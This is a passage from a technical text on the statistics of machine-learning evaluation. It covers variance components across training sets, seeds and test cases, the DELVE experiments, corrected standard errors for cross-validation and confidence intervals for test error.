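
To estimate the two variances, let $\bar y_i$ be the average loss on test set i and calculate two "mean squares":

$$MS_a=\frac{J}{I-1}\sum_i(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2,\qquad MS_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{I(J-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2$$

$MS_\varepsilon$ measures the spread of losses within the test sets, and its expected value is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. $MS_a$ measures the spread between the averages. These differ partly because the predictors differ and partly because each test set is finite, so the expected value of $MS_a$ is $J\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the estimates:

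$$\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2=MS_\varepsilon,\qquad \hat\sigma_a^2=\frac{MS_a-MS_\varepsilon}{J}$$

Substituting the variance components into the formula for the standard error gives $\sqrt{MS_a/(IJ)}$, which is the standard deviation of the $I$ averages divided by $\sqrt I$. The standard error can therefore be computed without separating the components, but the separate components are useful for planning the next experiment.

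### DELVE's linear regression example

The DELVE manual gives the output for linear regression on an artificial dataset, where the task is to predict a person's age from sex, income, number of siblings and favourite colour. The experiment uses absolute loss, with eight training sets and eight test sets of 128 cases each. The average loss is 15.10, only about 11% below the 16.90 from always guessing the median age.

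The output gives standard deviations of 1.494 for training sets and seeds together, and 13.08 for everything else. Squaring them gives variances of 2.23 and 171. Training sets and seeds therefore supply only 1.3% of the variance of a single loss. But averaging divides 2.23 by 8 and 171 by 1,024:

$$\frac{2.23}{8}+\frac{171}{1024}=0.279+0.167=0.446,\qquad \sqrt{0.446}=0.668$$

The smaller component accounts for 63% of the variance of the mean (0.279 of 0.446). Treating the 1,024 losses as independent would give a standard error of 0.41 instead of 0.67.

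The components also predict what other experiments would achieve.

| Training sets | Test cases for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.60 |
| 8 | unlimited | 0.53 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.47 |

Sixteen training sets with 128 test cases each give a lower standard error than eight training sets with unlimited test cases. Going from eight training sets to sixteen lowers the standard error from 0.67 to 0.55, even if each test set is halved to compensate.

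These predictions are rough because eight training sets are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Under the model's Gaussian assumptions, an approximate 95% interval for the standard deviation, estimated at 1.494, runs from about 0.5 to 3.7. The 63% share could be anywhere from about 14% to 91%.

### Negative variance estimates

The estimate $(MS_a-MS_\varepsilon)/J$ of $\sigma_a^2$ can be negative, even though a variance can't. If the predictors hardly differ, both mean squares estimate nearly the same number, and either can come out larger by chance. With eight training sets and large test sets, $MS_a$ is smaller than $MS_\varepsilon$ in 57% of experiments when $\sigma_a^2$ is zero. It is still smaller in about 16% when the training-set part and the test part contribute equally to the variance of the mean.

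The usual practice, which DELVE follows, is to replace a negative estimate with zero. This makes the estimates too large on average, because it corrects only underestimates. A reported zero is weak evidence that the training set doesn't matter, particularly with only two or three training sets.

### One test set for all the training sets

Real datasets are usually too small to provide separate test sets, so DELVE tests every predictor on the same J cases. Rasmussen calls this the 2-way design. The model gains a term $b_j$ for the difficulty of test case j, which is now the same for every predictor:

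$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The variance of $b_j$ is the test-case component $\sigma_C^2$, and the variance of the new, smaller remainder is $\sigma_E^2$. The standard error becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{IJ}}$$

Training more predictors doesn't reduce the middle term, because they all face the same test cases.

There are now three mean squares. $MS_a$ is the same as before. $MS_C$ does the same job for the test cases, using $\bar y_j$, the average loss on case j over all predictors. $MS_E$ measures what remains after allowing for both:

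$$MS_C=\frac{I}{J-1}\sum_j(\bar y_j-\bar y)^2,\qquad MS_E=\frac{1}{(I-1)(J-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(y_{ij}-\bar y_i-\bar y_j+\bar y)^2$$

Their expected values are $I\sigma_C^2+\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, so the estimates are

$$\hat\sigma_E^2=MS_E,\qquad\hat\sigma_C^2=\frac{MS_C-MS_E}{I},\qquad\hat\sigma_a^2=\frac{MS_a-MS_E}{J}$$

Here is an invented example, much smaller than anyone should use.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
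|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Training set B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The mean squares are $MS_a=1.5$, $MS_C=26$ and $MS_E=2$. The test-case component is (26 − 2)/2 = 12. The training-set component is (1.5 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.17, which the researcher would report as zero. The two predictors average 5 and 6, but the gap between them ranges from −1 to 3 across the three cases, so a difference of 1 in the averages could easily be noise.

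Suppose there are L test cases in total. If each of the I training sets gets its own share of them, the test noise in the mean loss is $(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_E^2)/L$. If every predictor is tested on all L cases, the test noise is $\sigma_C^2/L+\sigma_E^2/(IL)$, which is never larger, so a common test set is better when test cases are scarce. However, it produces I times as many losses, and in 1996 disk space to store them was a real constraint. For a fixed number of stored losses, separate test sets are better because every loss comes from a new test case.

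### Why one training set is not enough

With I = 1, $MS_a$ is zero divided by zero, because a single average has no spread. A researcher can still calculate an error bar from the test cases, but it reflects only the variation among test cases. For the variance components in DELVE's linear regression example, one training set and 128 test cases give an error bar of about 1.2, but the actual standard deviation around G(n) is 1.9. With 10,000 test cases, the error bar shrinks to 0.13, but the actual standard deviation is still 1.5.

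Reusing a seed can hide variance in the same way. Rasmussen and colleagues tell users to give the method a different seed for every training set, so that $a_i$, and therefore the standard error, includes the variation from training randomness. If someone uses one seed throughout, and its initial weights happen to be good whatever the training data, every loss in the table will be too low by a similar amount. This error doesn't show up in the spread between training sets, so the standard error leaves it out.

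In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained networks that take one function as input and predict another. Each input was a polynomial, and the target was half its derivative plus twice its square, with no noise. They drew 50 training sets of 250 functions and trained four types of network on each, using the same 15 saved initialisations. For most types, some initialisations had consistently higher error than others on all 50 training sets. When the output points lay on a regular grid, the initialisation usually explained more of the variance in error than the training set did.

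Reusing initialisations was right for their purpose of separating the two effects. It is less efficient for estimating G(n), because the part of the seed variance that persists across training sets is then averaged over 15 initialisations instead of 750 runs.

### Dividing a budget among training sets, seeds and test cases

Now suppose that a researcher trains M seeds on each of I training sets, with a new seed for every run, and tests all the predictors on the same J cases. The variance of the average loss is

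$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{IM}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{IMJ}$$

Each component shrinks with the number of separate draws of its source. This is slightly simplified because it leaves out the interaction between training set and test case. A test case may be unusually hard after training on one particular set, whatever the seed, and using more seeds doesn't average this out. The interaction needs its own term, divided by IJ, but this term is small when there are many test cases. If every training set has its own test set, $\sigma_C^2$ is also divided by IJ.

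Take $\sigma_T^2$ = 0.04 and $\sigma_S^2$ = 0.02, ignore the test terms, and allow ten training runs.

| Training sets | Seeds on each | Training-set term | Seed term | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The seed term is the same in every row because there are always ten runs with ten different seeds. Putting all ten runs on one training set gives seven times the variance of using ten sets. For a fixed number of runs, more training sets never increase the variance of the mean, even when $\sigma_T^2$ is smaller than the seed variance, as it is for networks like those of Yen and colleagues.

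The test terms also limit the precision of the estimate. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. Its agents move around small maps, which serve as the test cases. For one agent the variance component for maps was 0.091. With 64 test maps, this component alone gives a 95% margin of about ±7.4 percentage points in the success rate, so no number of training runs could bring the margin for unseen maps down to ±5 points.

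### When extra seeds are worth running

Extra seeds are useful when there are no more training sets to use. With two training sets and the components above, going from one seed to five per training set lowers the variance from 0.030 to 0.022, and infinitely many would lower it to 0.020. If the components were 0.005 for training sets and 0.055 for seeds, going from one seed to five would lower it from 0.030 to 0.008.

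So the value of seeds depends on the ratio of the variance components, which differs between problems. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) concludes that in deep learning the initial weights contribute much less variance than the division of the data into training and test sets. Yen and colleagues' regular-grid experiments showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that their targets had no noise, which removes one source of difference between training sets.

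A new training set may also cost more than a new seed, for example if people have to label the cases. If preparing a training set costs $c_T$ and a run costs $c_S$, the variance from training is lowest for a given budget when

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2}\cdot\frac{c_T}{c_S}}$$

With the variance components from the table, and if making a training set uses as much of the budget as eight runs, the formula gives two seeds per set. If making training sets uses none of the budget, the formula gives zero, so one seed per set is best.

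Running at least two seeds per training set is also the only way to separate $\sigma_S^2$ from $\sigma_T^2$. The earlier invented table has two seeds on each of three training sets. The mean square between seeds is 0.04, which estimates $\sigma_S^2$. The mean square between training sets is 0.14, so the estimate of $\sigma_T^2$ is (0.14 − 0.04)/2 = 0.05. Training sets had appeared to account for 70% of the variance, but some of that was seed noise left after averaging two seeds, and the corrected share is 56%. Six training sets with one seed each would have lowered the standard error from 0.15 to 0.12.

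Finally, extra seeds average out the part of the test-set noise that differs from run to run. Using simulated data with 100 training cases, Eve and colleagues found that this part was 65% of the noise for a random-feature model with 50 features, 55% for a neural network, and only 1% for an average of 200 randomised trees, which already averages out its own randomness.

Evaluating each trained predictor several times helps more when evaluation noise makes up a larger share of the variance. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 5-point gap in final success between two agents takes 43 training seeds with one evaluation each and 36 with three, because most of the variance is between seeds. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance is evaluation noise, and three evaluations per seed reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to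 46.

### Comparing two methods

To compare two methods, a researcher trains both on the same training sets, tests them on the same cases and subtracts one loss from the other. The same analysis-of-variance models then apply to the differences, with μ as the difference in expected loss. Pairing helps because much of the variation affects both methods alike and cancels.

DELVE's example compares linear regression with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training cases. On the same age task, the nearest-neighbour method's average loss is 13.29, which is 1.81 lower than linear regression's. The standard error of this difference is 0.35, about half that of linear regression's loss. The variance from training sets and seeds is 2.23 for linear regression's loss but 0.26 for the difference, so a training set that was bad for one method was usually bad for the other.

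When each training set has its own test set, the I average differences are independent and a t test applies. The t statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error, is 5.17. We compare it with a t distribution with I − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only a few training sets. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods had equal expected loss, is 0.0013.

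Allowing for uncertainty in the standard error can change the p-value substantially. Rasmussen compares the same methods under squared loss, using four training sets of 256 cases. The difference is 3.5 standard errors, which would give a p-value of 0.0005 if the standard error were known. With only four training sets, the p-value is 0.04. In a Bayesian analysis, Rasmussen found a 2.3% probability that the true difference has the opposite sign. He did not adopt this analysis for DELVE, partly because the result depends on the prior for $\sigma_a^2$, which four training sets can do little to correct.

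With a common test set the average differences are no longer independent, so DELVE uses a quasi-F test instead:

$$F=\frac{IJ\bar y^2+MS_E}{MS_a+MS_C}$$

If the methods have equal expected loss, the ratio's numerator and denominator have the same expected value, $J\sigma_a^2+I\sigma_C^2+2\sigma_E^2$. A ratio well above 1 is therefore evidence that their expected losses differ. The test is only approximate, so Rasmussen simulated losses for two equally good methods, 1,000 times for each of 16 combinations of variances. With two training sets and a large training-set effect, the test gave p-values near zero too often. With four training sets, this problem nearly disappeared. With fewer than four training sets, DELVE reports any p-value under 0.05 as "p < 0.05".

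### The Boston housing experiments

Rasmussen used these designs to compare seven regression methods, from linear regression to neural networks and Gaussian processes. One test used the Boston housing data, a popular benchmark with 506 cases. The task is to predict the median house price in an area from 13 measurements, such as the crime rate. He kept 250 cases as a common test set and split the other 256 into eight training sets of 32 cases, four of 64, or two of 128.

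The standard errors were so large that few differences were significant. Differences of 10–20% in expected loss often went undetected, although they would matter in practice. Dividing the data differently would not have helped enough, because neither the training part nor the test part could more than double, which would shrink the error bars by a factor of about 1.4 at best. Rasmussen points out that papers had reported differences of a few percent on even smaller datasets.

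The methods' individual error bars were also a poor guide to whether their performance differed significantly. With 64 training cases, two versions of Gaussian-process regression had overlapping error bars, but the paired test found a difference between them with a p-value under 1%. With 128 cases, the error bars of the nearest-neighbour method and a spline method were clearly apart, but the test found no significant difference, because two training sets provide very little information about the variance between training sets.

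### The robot-arm experiments

For larger experiments, Rasmussen used two families of simulated robot arm data. In the kin family, the task is to predict how far the end of an eight-link arm is from a fixed point. In the pumadyn family, it is to predict the angular acceleration of the last link of a Puma 560 arm. Each family has eight datasets, one for each combination of 8 or 32 inputs, a fairly linear or non-linear relationship, and medium or high noise.

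Each dataset has 8,192 cases, half of them for testing. The experiments used eight training sets at each size from 64 to 512 cases, each with 512 test cases, and four training sets of 1,024 cases, each with 1,024 test cases. The standard errors were now mostly small, and many differences were significant. Gaussian processes did well on every kind of dataset. On one non-linear pumadyn task with 32 inputs, they did better with 64 training cases than an ensemble of conventional neural networks did with 1,024.

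Rasmussen also tested bagging, which trains a method on many bootstrap samples and averages the predictions. He applied it to MARS, which fits splines. Bagging lowered the squared loss in 76 of 80 combinations of dataset and training-set size. The average improvement was 25% with 64 training cases and 4% with 1,024. In the worst of the four exceptions, the bagged version's loss was 24% higher, but the p-value was 0.44, so even eight training sets with 512 test cases each can produce a large difference by chance.

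A Bayesian neural network had large standard errors on several tasks with small training sets. Rasmussen suspected that its random search for good weights had failed on individual sets, but he ran only one seed per set, so he couldn't tell a failed run from a difficult training set. A second seed per set would have helped to separate them.

The results also depend on the choice of problems. The conventional networks did worse than bagged MARS on non-linear and high-dimensional tasks, contrary to the common belief that networks are especially good at them. But MARS did badly on the kin family and the networks did badly on pumadyn, so Rasmussen wanted more families of data before drawing a firm conclusion. The standard error for one dataset accounts for variation across training sets and test cases from that dataset, but not across problems.

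The experiments in the thesis took about six months of computer time, which was substantial then. Each method was limited to eight hours on each training set.

### Losses that are not Gaussian

The models assume that the effects and the remainder are Gaussian, but squared losses can't be negative, and a few outliers often account for much of the total. Non-Gaussian losses make the component estimates noisier but don't bias them, as long as the draws are independent and have finite variance. Replacing negative estimates with zero does bias them. The p-values, however, depend on the Gaussian assumption.

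Rasmussen replies that the t and F tests are fairly robust to small departures from normality, and that taking differences removes the most obvious problem, since a difference can be negative. He also shows that as one difference grows without limit, both the mean and the estimated standard deviation grow, and the t statistic tends towards 1, which is never significant. Outliers therefore tend to hide real differences rather than create false ones.

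A significant difference between two methods can therefore stop being significant when the worse method does even worse. If one method beats another by 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 1.6, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 on eight training sets, the mean difference is 1.85 and t is 21. If the losing method instead fails on the last training set, making that difference 40, the mean difference rises to 6.6, but t falls to 1.4 and the result is no longer significant. Rasmussen says he saw this many times, and advises always looking at the mean difference as well as the p-value.

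He rejects a proposal by Prechelt to remove up to 10% of the losses as outliers and test the logarithms of the rest. He argues that a user who doesn't care about large errors should choose a loss function that reflects this. One method can also have a lower average log loss than another but a higher average loss.

This reply is convincing for comparisons, but less so for the expected loss of a single method, because a small experiment can miss rare failures. If a method fails badly on one training set in fifty, about 85% of experiments with eight training sets will contain no failure at all. In those experiments, both the average loss and its standard error will be too low.

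## Theory of splitting one dataset many times

When a dataset is too small to supply several non-overlapping training sets, a researcher can split it in several ways. The splits share cases, so the standard error for independent results no longer applies.

### Splitting schemes and their training-set sizes

Let N be the number of cases in the dataset. There are three common ways to split it.

- **Hold-out** makes one division into $n_{train}$ training cases and $n_{test}$ test cases. The test loss is an unbiased estimate of $G(n_{train})$.
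- **Repeated random splits** make K divisions of these sizes, each drawn independently and usually with a new seed, and average the K test losses. Some cases may land in several test sets and others in none. The average estimates $G(n_{train})$ for any K.
- **K-fold cross-validation** shuffles the cases once and cuts them into K equal parts, called folds. Each fold serves once as the test set for a predictor trained on the other K − 1, so every case is a test case exactly once. The average estimates G(N(K − 1)/K), not G(N). Setting K = N gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates G(N − 1).

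The formula for least squares with Gaussian inputs shows the size of the mismatch. With 10 inputs, noise variance 1 and 40 cases, G(40) is 1.34.

| Folds K | Training cases | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 36 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 39 | 1.36 |

Repeating 5-fold cross-validation with new shuffles makes the average converge to 1.48, which is 10% higher than G(40). The average can instead be too low near the peak in loss, where a smaller training set sometimes gives a lower loss.

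The mismatch can also change a ranking. In the earlier example, the five-input and ten-input regressions tie at 61 training cases. With 70 cases, 5-fold cross-validation trains on 56 and so favours the five-input regression, although the ten-input one does better when trained on all 70.

According to Bates and colleagues, the mismatch is typically of order $1/N$ when the number of parameters is fixed, so it becomes negligible next to a standard error of order $1/\sqrt N$. When the number of inputs grows in proportion to N and K is fixed, the mismatch tends to a constant and eventually becomes much larger than the standard error. They also simulated the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, with 500 inputs, four of which affected the output. With 50 cases, 10-fold cross-validation estimated the loss at 2.61 on average, while the true expected loss was 2.37. With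 100 cases, the figures were 1.61 and 1.54.

### The covariance between splits

Suppose the K test losses each have variance v, and each pair has covariance c. The variance of their sum is K variances plus K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing by K² gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{v}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,c$$

More splits shrink the v term towards zero, but the whole expression tends to c.

With random splits, the splits and seeds are independent draws once the dataset is fixed, so the results share only the dataset. The covariance c therefore equals the variance, across datasets of N cases, of the average over all possible splits. It would be zero only if every dataset gave the same average. More splits bring the estimate closer to the average for this particular dataset, which may be some way from $G(n_{train})$.

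Two splits of one dataset can share cases in three ways. With random 80/20 splits, on average, the two test sets have a fifth of their cases in common, the two training sets have four fifths in common, and four fifths of the test cases in one split are training cases in the other. K-fold cross-validation removes the overlap between test sets, but with ten folds any two training sets still share eight ninths of their cases, and each test case is used to train the other nine predictors.

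### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

The naive standard error takes the sample variance S² of the K results and divides it by K. That makes two mistakes. It leaves out the covariance term, and it uses S² to estimate v, when the expected value of S² is only v − c because the shared part of the results doesn't show up in their spread. With ρ = c/v as the correlation between splits, the true variance of the average is the expected value of S² times

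$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A value for ρ has to come from somewhere other than the K results. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, approximate it by $n_{test}/N$. This value is exact if the training set has no effect on the losses, so that results are correlated only through shared test cases. Two random test sets share $n_{test}^2/N$ cases on average. If one case's loss has variance u, the covariance between the two averages is u/N and the variance of each is $u/n_{test}$, and the ratio is $n_{test}/N$. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is $n_{test}/n_{train}$, and the corrected standard error is

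$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\left(\frac1K+\frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}\right)S^2}$$

For 20 splits at 80/20, the factor in brackets is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, compared with 0.05 in the naive formula, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. If the 20 results have a standard deviation of 0.20, the naive standard error is 0.045 and the corrected one is 0.11. With 200 splits, the naive standard error is about seven times too small, because it keeps shrinking as splits are added while the actual uncertainty hardly changes.

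The assumption about training sets is crude. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance that separates the two roles of each case, as a test case and as a training case. Its leading terms depend on three constants. $V_{test}$ is the variance of a case's own loss, averaged over training sets. $V_{train}$ is the variance of a training case's effect on R, multiplied by the training-set size. C is the covariance between the two effects of the same case. For K-fold, and for random splits in the limit of many splits, the variance is approximately

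$$\frac{V_{test}+V_{train}+2C}{N}$$

The Nadeau–Bengio value of ρ comes from keeping only $V_{test}$. If $V_{train}$ were as large as $V_{test}$ and C were zero, ρ for 80/20 splits would be 0.32 instead of 0.20. For 20 splits, the factor would then be 0.52, and the true standard error would be 1.3 times the corrected one.

The correction can also make the interval too wide. An unstable method, or one with large seed variance, adds noise that differs from split to split, which raises v but not c, so ρ falls. Eve and colleagues point out that under the approximation, five 80/20 splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its limit, but in their experiments the noise from finite test data kept falling well beyond five splits.

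The derivation also does not carry over to K-fold, although the formula is easy to apply there. The folds share no test cases, so when the training set has no effect, the covariance is zero and the naive formula is correct. In that case, the correction would roughly double the variance estimate unnecessarily with ten folds.

### Why one K-fold run cannot supply an unbiased variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no method for estimating c from the results themselves can be unbiased for every distribution of the data. Such a method would make the approximation unnecessary.

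Let μ be the expected loss that the run estimates and m = N/K the number of cases in a fold. The N losses from one run are interchangeable except for their folds, so three numbers describe their whole covariance matrix: $a_1$, the variance of each loss; $a_2$, the covariance of two losses in the same fold; and $a_3$, the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the average is

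$$\frac{1}{N}\,a_1+\frac{m-1}{N}\,a_2+\frac{N-m}{N}\,a_3$$

The variance is quadratic in the losses, and the proof reduces to considering estimators that are also quadratic. These are weighted sums of the average squared loss, the average product of two losses in the same fold and the average product of two losses in different folds. The expected values of these averages are $a_1+\mu^2$, $a_2+\mu^2$ and $a_3+\mu^2$. To reproduce the variance, the weights must be 1/N, (m − 1)/N and (N − m)/N. These add up to 1, which leaves an extra μ² in the expected value. Removing it requires weights that add up to zero, so no weights meet both requirements.

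An error common to all N losses looks the same as a higher or lower expected loss. Differences within folds and between fold averages give plenty of information about some parts of the covariance matrix. But one run gives only one overall average, and a single observation of a quantity is not enough to estimate its variance.

Random splits have a similar limitation. Eve and colleagues cite a proof by Nadeau and Bengio that no linear or quadratic function of the individual test losses is, in general, an unbiased estimator of the variance of their average.

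The theorem rules out only an estimator that works for all distributions and uses just the losses from one ordinary run. A researcher can still get error bars by doing extra training runs or by assuming something about the method.

An old way to use extra runs is to split the dataset in half and cross-validate within each half, which gives two results from separate data. Bates and colleagues consider the resulting standard errors much too conservative, because each predictor trains on less than half of the cases.

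### Cross-validation follows G, not R

An error bar also has to refer to a specific quantity. A user who runs cross-validation and then trains on all N cases wants to know the R of that final predictor. For ordinary least squares, the proof by Bates and colleagues shows why cross-validation is uninformative about this R.

Suppose the linear model is correct and the noise is Gaussian. Adding any linear function of the inputs to all the targets shifts every fitted prediction by the same function, so the cross-validation losses don't change. These losses therefore depend on the data only through the inputs and the residuals of the full least-squares fit, while R depends only on the fitted weights. Given the inputs, the residuals and the fitted weights are independent (a classical result), so the cross-validation estimate and R are also independent.

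So if a colleague had the same inputs but a fresh set of noisy targets, the user would learn as much about their own R from the colleague's cross-validation result as from their own.

The inputs still make the cross-validation estimate and R correlated, but only weakly. For Gaussian inputs, the inputs account for 1/(n − d) of Var(R). In the running example, with 10 inputs and 31 training cases, this is 1/21, so noise in the training targets causes about 95% of the variance of R, and cross-validation can't detect any of it. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the estimate and R goes to zero as d and n grow in proportion.

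The same argument applies to hold-out followed by retraining on all the data, to the bootstrap, and to Mallows's $C_p$, which is the training loss plus a penalty for the number of weights. In simulations with logistic regression, a classification method, the correlation with R was small but not zero.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues use more computation to get an error bar. Their scheme measures how far off the cross-validation estimate is, using cases held out from cross-validation.

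1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds and record the average loss.
3. Train one predictor on all K − 1 folds together and record its average loss on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two averages. Call this a.
5. Divide the variance of the losses on the fold set aside by the number of cases in it. Call this b.
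6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, then subtract the average b from the average a.

The squared difference a in step 4 is too large as a measure of cross-validation's squared error, because it also includes noise from the finite fold set aside. The average loss on that fold differs from R by noise that has mean zero and, given the other K − 1 folds, is independent of the cross-validation result. The expected value of a is therefore the mean squared error of cross-validation around R plus the noise variance, which b estimates. If a averages 0.09 and b averages 0.05, the mean squared error is about 0.04, and the standard error is about 0.2.

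This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the losses come from many runs on different parts of the data. The estimate is unbiased for (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on N(K − 1)/K cases, and multiplying it by (K − 1)/K approximates the error for the full dataset. The standard error is kept between the value for N independent losses and √K times that value. The same runs can also be used to correct for the training-size mismatch.

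With ten folds, the algorithm as written trains 100 predictors for each division, and the experiments used 200 divisions, or 20,000 training runs. This is manageable for linear regression but impractical for a large network.

The interval is also for R, although cross-validation estimates G better. Bates and colleagues chose R because the subtraction works for it, and they did not know how to estimate the error around G in the same way. For least squares, an interval for G could be narrower, so theirs will tend to be wider than necessary when used for G.

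### Stability and normal intervals

An assumption about the method can replace extra runs. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that the K-fold estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the method is stable enough. Their target is the average R of the K predictors trained in the run, not G or the R of the final predictor.

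Let a predictor's deviation be its loss on a new test case minus its R, and let γ be the average squared change in the deviation when one training case is replaced by a fresh one. Let σ² be the variance across test cases of the loss averaged over training sets. The theorem requires nγ/σ² to go to zero as the training-set size n grows. The deviation then depends almost entirely on the test case, so the N deviations in the K-fold average behave like N independent numbers.

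Stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model using a few training cases at a time, meets the condition under standard assumptions, with γ of order 1/n². Bayle and colleagues also list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and ensembles as having known stability guarantees. With a fixed number of folds, such as ten, a weaker condition is enough.

They give two estimates of σ². One is simply the variance of all N losses around their average, which makes the 95% interval

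$$\bar y\pm1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

This is the naive interval that Bates and colleagues criticise for ignoring the covariances. Both papers can be right, because they differ in target and sample size. Variation in R between training sets contributes to the error in estimating G, but not to the error in estimating the average R of these K predictors. Bates and colleagues also doubt that stability holds with few cases or many inputs. In one of their simulations, a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, the naive variance was too small by a factor of 2.65.

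O'Connell and Speiser show when the naive interval also works for G. They prove a normal limit centred on G at the training-set size used, with a variance that includes $V_{train}$ and C. Both constants vanish in the limit when the method minimises the same smooth loss that the researcher reports, because near the minimum a small change in the fitted weights hardly changes the expected loss. This holds for least squares scored by squared loss. It may not hold for least squares scored by absolute loss, because the mean and the median differ when the noise is skewed, and an extra training case can then change R at first order.

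Even then, the large-sample formula understates the variance because it leaves out terms that are never negative. In the least-squares example with 10 inputs, the noise from testing on as many cases as the method trains on has a standard deviation of 0.39 with 31 cases and 0.15 with 111. The standard deviation of R across training sets, given earlier, is 0.29 and 0.05 respectively. Leaving out the variation in R is a serious mistake with the smaller dataset and a minor one with the larger.

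Two other recent results relax the conditions. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves that averages over repeated random splits or repeated K-fold are asymptotically normal around their expected value over datasets, which here is G at the training-set size used. The fitted models may converge at any rate and to any limit, subject to a mild stability condition. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) covers estimators that, like K-fold, evaluate each fold with a model trained on the others. It allows nγ/σ² to stay bounded instead of going to zero, provided a locality condition makes the contributions to the covariance uncorrelated in large samples.

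Seeds need separate treatment. Bayle and colleagues hold a method's seed fixed, and O'Connell and Speiser either fix it or average over it. G averages over seeds, so an interval built on these results can be too narrow for G when a method's loss varies a lot with the seed.

### Comparisons are less stable than single methods

When a researcher compares two methods, the loss in the theorem is the difference between their losses on the same case. Pairing is useful because it makes σ² smaller, but the stability condition divides by σ². If two methods make nearly the same predictions, σ² may be so small that the changes caused by swapping a training case are no longer negligible relative to it.

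Bayle and colleagues saw this when they weakened the penalty on a neural network and grew deeper trees in a random forest. Every test they tried, except the one based on a single hold-out set, then found false differences more than the nominal 5% of the time. Intervals for each method separately were still good.

*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) finds the same weakness in a much simpler method, soft thresholding, which shrinks every estimated weight by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. In a simulation comparing two soft-thresholding fits, the interval of Bayle and colleagues contained the true difference too rarely. An alternative interval contained it more often than intended, but was several orders of magnitude wider, too wide to be useful in practice. These intervals are therefore least trustworthy for small differences between similar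 methods, which benchmark papers often report.

### How many folds

For a given number of training runs, K-fold usually beats random splits. O'Connell and Speiser attribute the difference to "split noise", which arises because random splits test on some cases more often than others, whereas K-fold tests on each case equally often. If only $V_{test}$ matters, five random 80/20 splits have 1.8 times the variance of one 5-fold run, and 20 splits still have 1.2 times. With random splits, however, the researcher can choose the test fraction and the number of runs separately.

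O'Connell and Speiser also show that, to first order, the variance of K-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on K. Under further conditions, the best use of a fixed number of training runs is one division with as many folds as possible. With 20 runs, for example, one 20-fold cross-validation is better than four repeats of 5-fold. Using more folds also reduces the training-size mismatch.

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion by analysing the worst case. It measures error around the R of the predictor trained on all the data, and splits it mainly into two parts: the covariance between folds, and the squared gap between that R and the average R of the K fold predictors. For any method that minimises its training error, some distribution of the data makes the mean squared error of K-fold at least of order √K/N, whereas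 a fresh test set of N cases would give order 1/N. For some methods the error is of order K/N, no better than testing on a single fold.

The main example is a classifier that ignores its inputs and always predicts the more common label in the training set. When the two labels are almost equally common, a single case can flip every prediction, and because the training sets overlap, the errors in different folds are correlated. Three folds give an error of order 1/N here, and using many folds is worse. For another method that learns linear functions, the gap in R dominates and leave-one-out is better, so no K is best for every problem.

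The two papers disagree less than it seems. O'Connell and Speiser's result on K assumes that the joint effects of several cases on the estimate are small, and this assumption fails for the majority rule near a tie. Most regression methods change gradually as cases are added or removed, so a large K is a sensible default for them. Methods that can switch abruptly between very different predictors, for example by selecting a different set of inputs, are more like the majority rule.

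## Training repeatedly while changing one source of randomness

For most modern methods no formula gives the variance components, so researchers measure them by retraining. They usually vary one source at a time and hold the others fixed. For example, they might train 100 or 200 times with different initial weights but the same training set, test set, tuning and other seeds, then record the standard deviation of the test losses. They repeat this for the case order, the data split and so on, and rank the sources by standard deviation. A final batch of runs with nothing changed shows how much variation the hardware adds.

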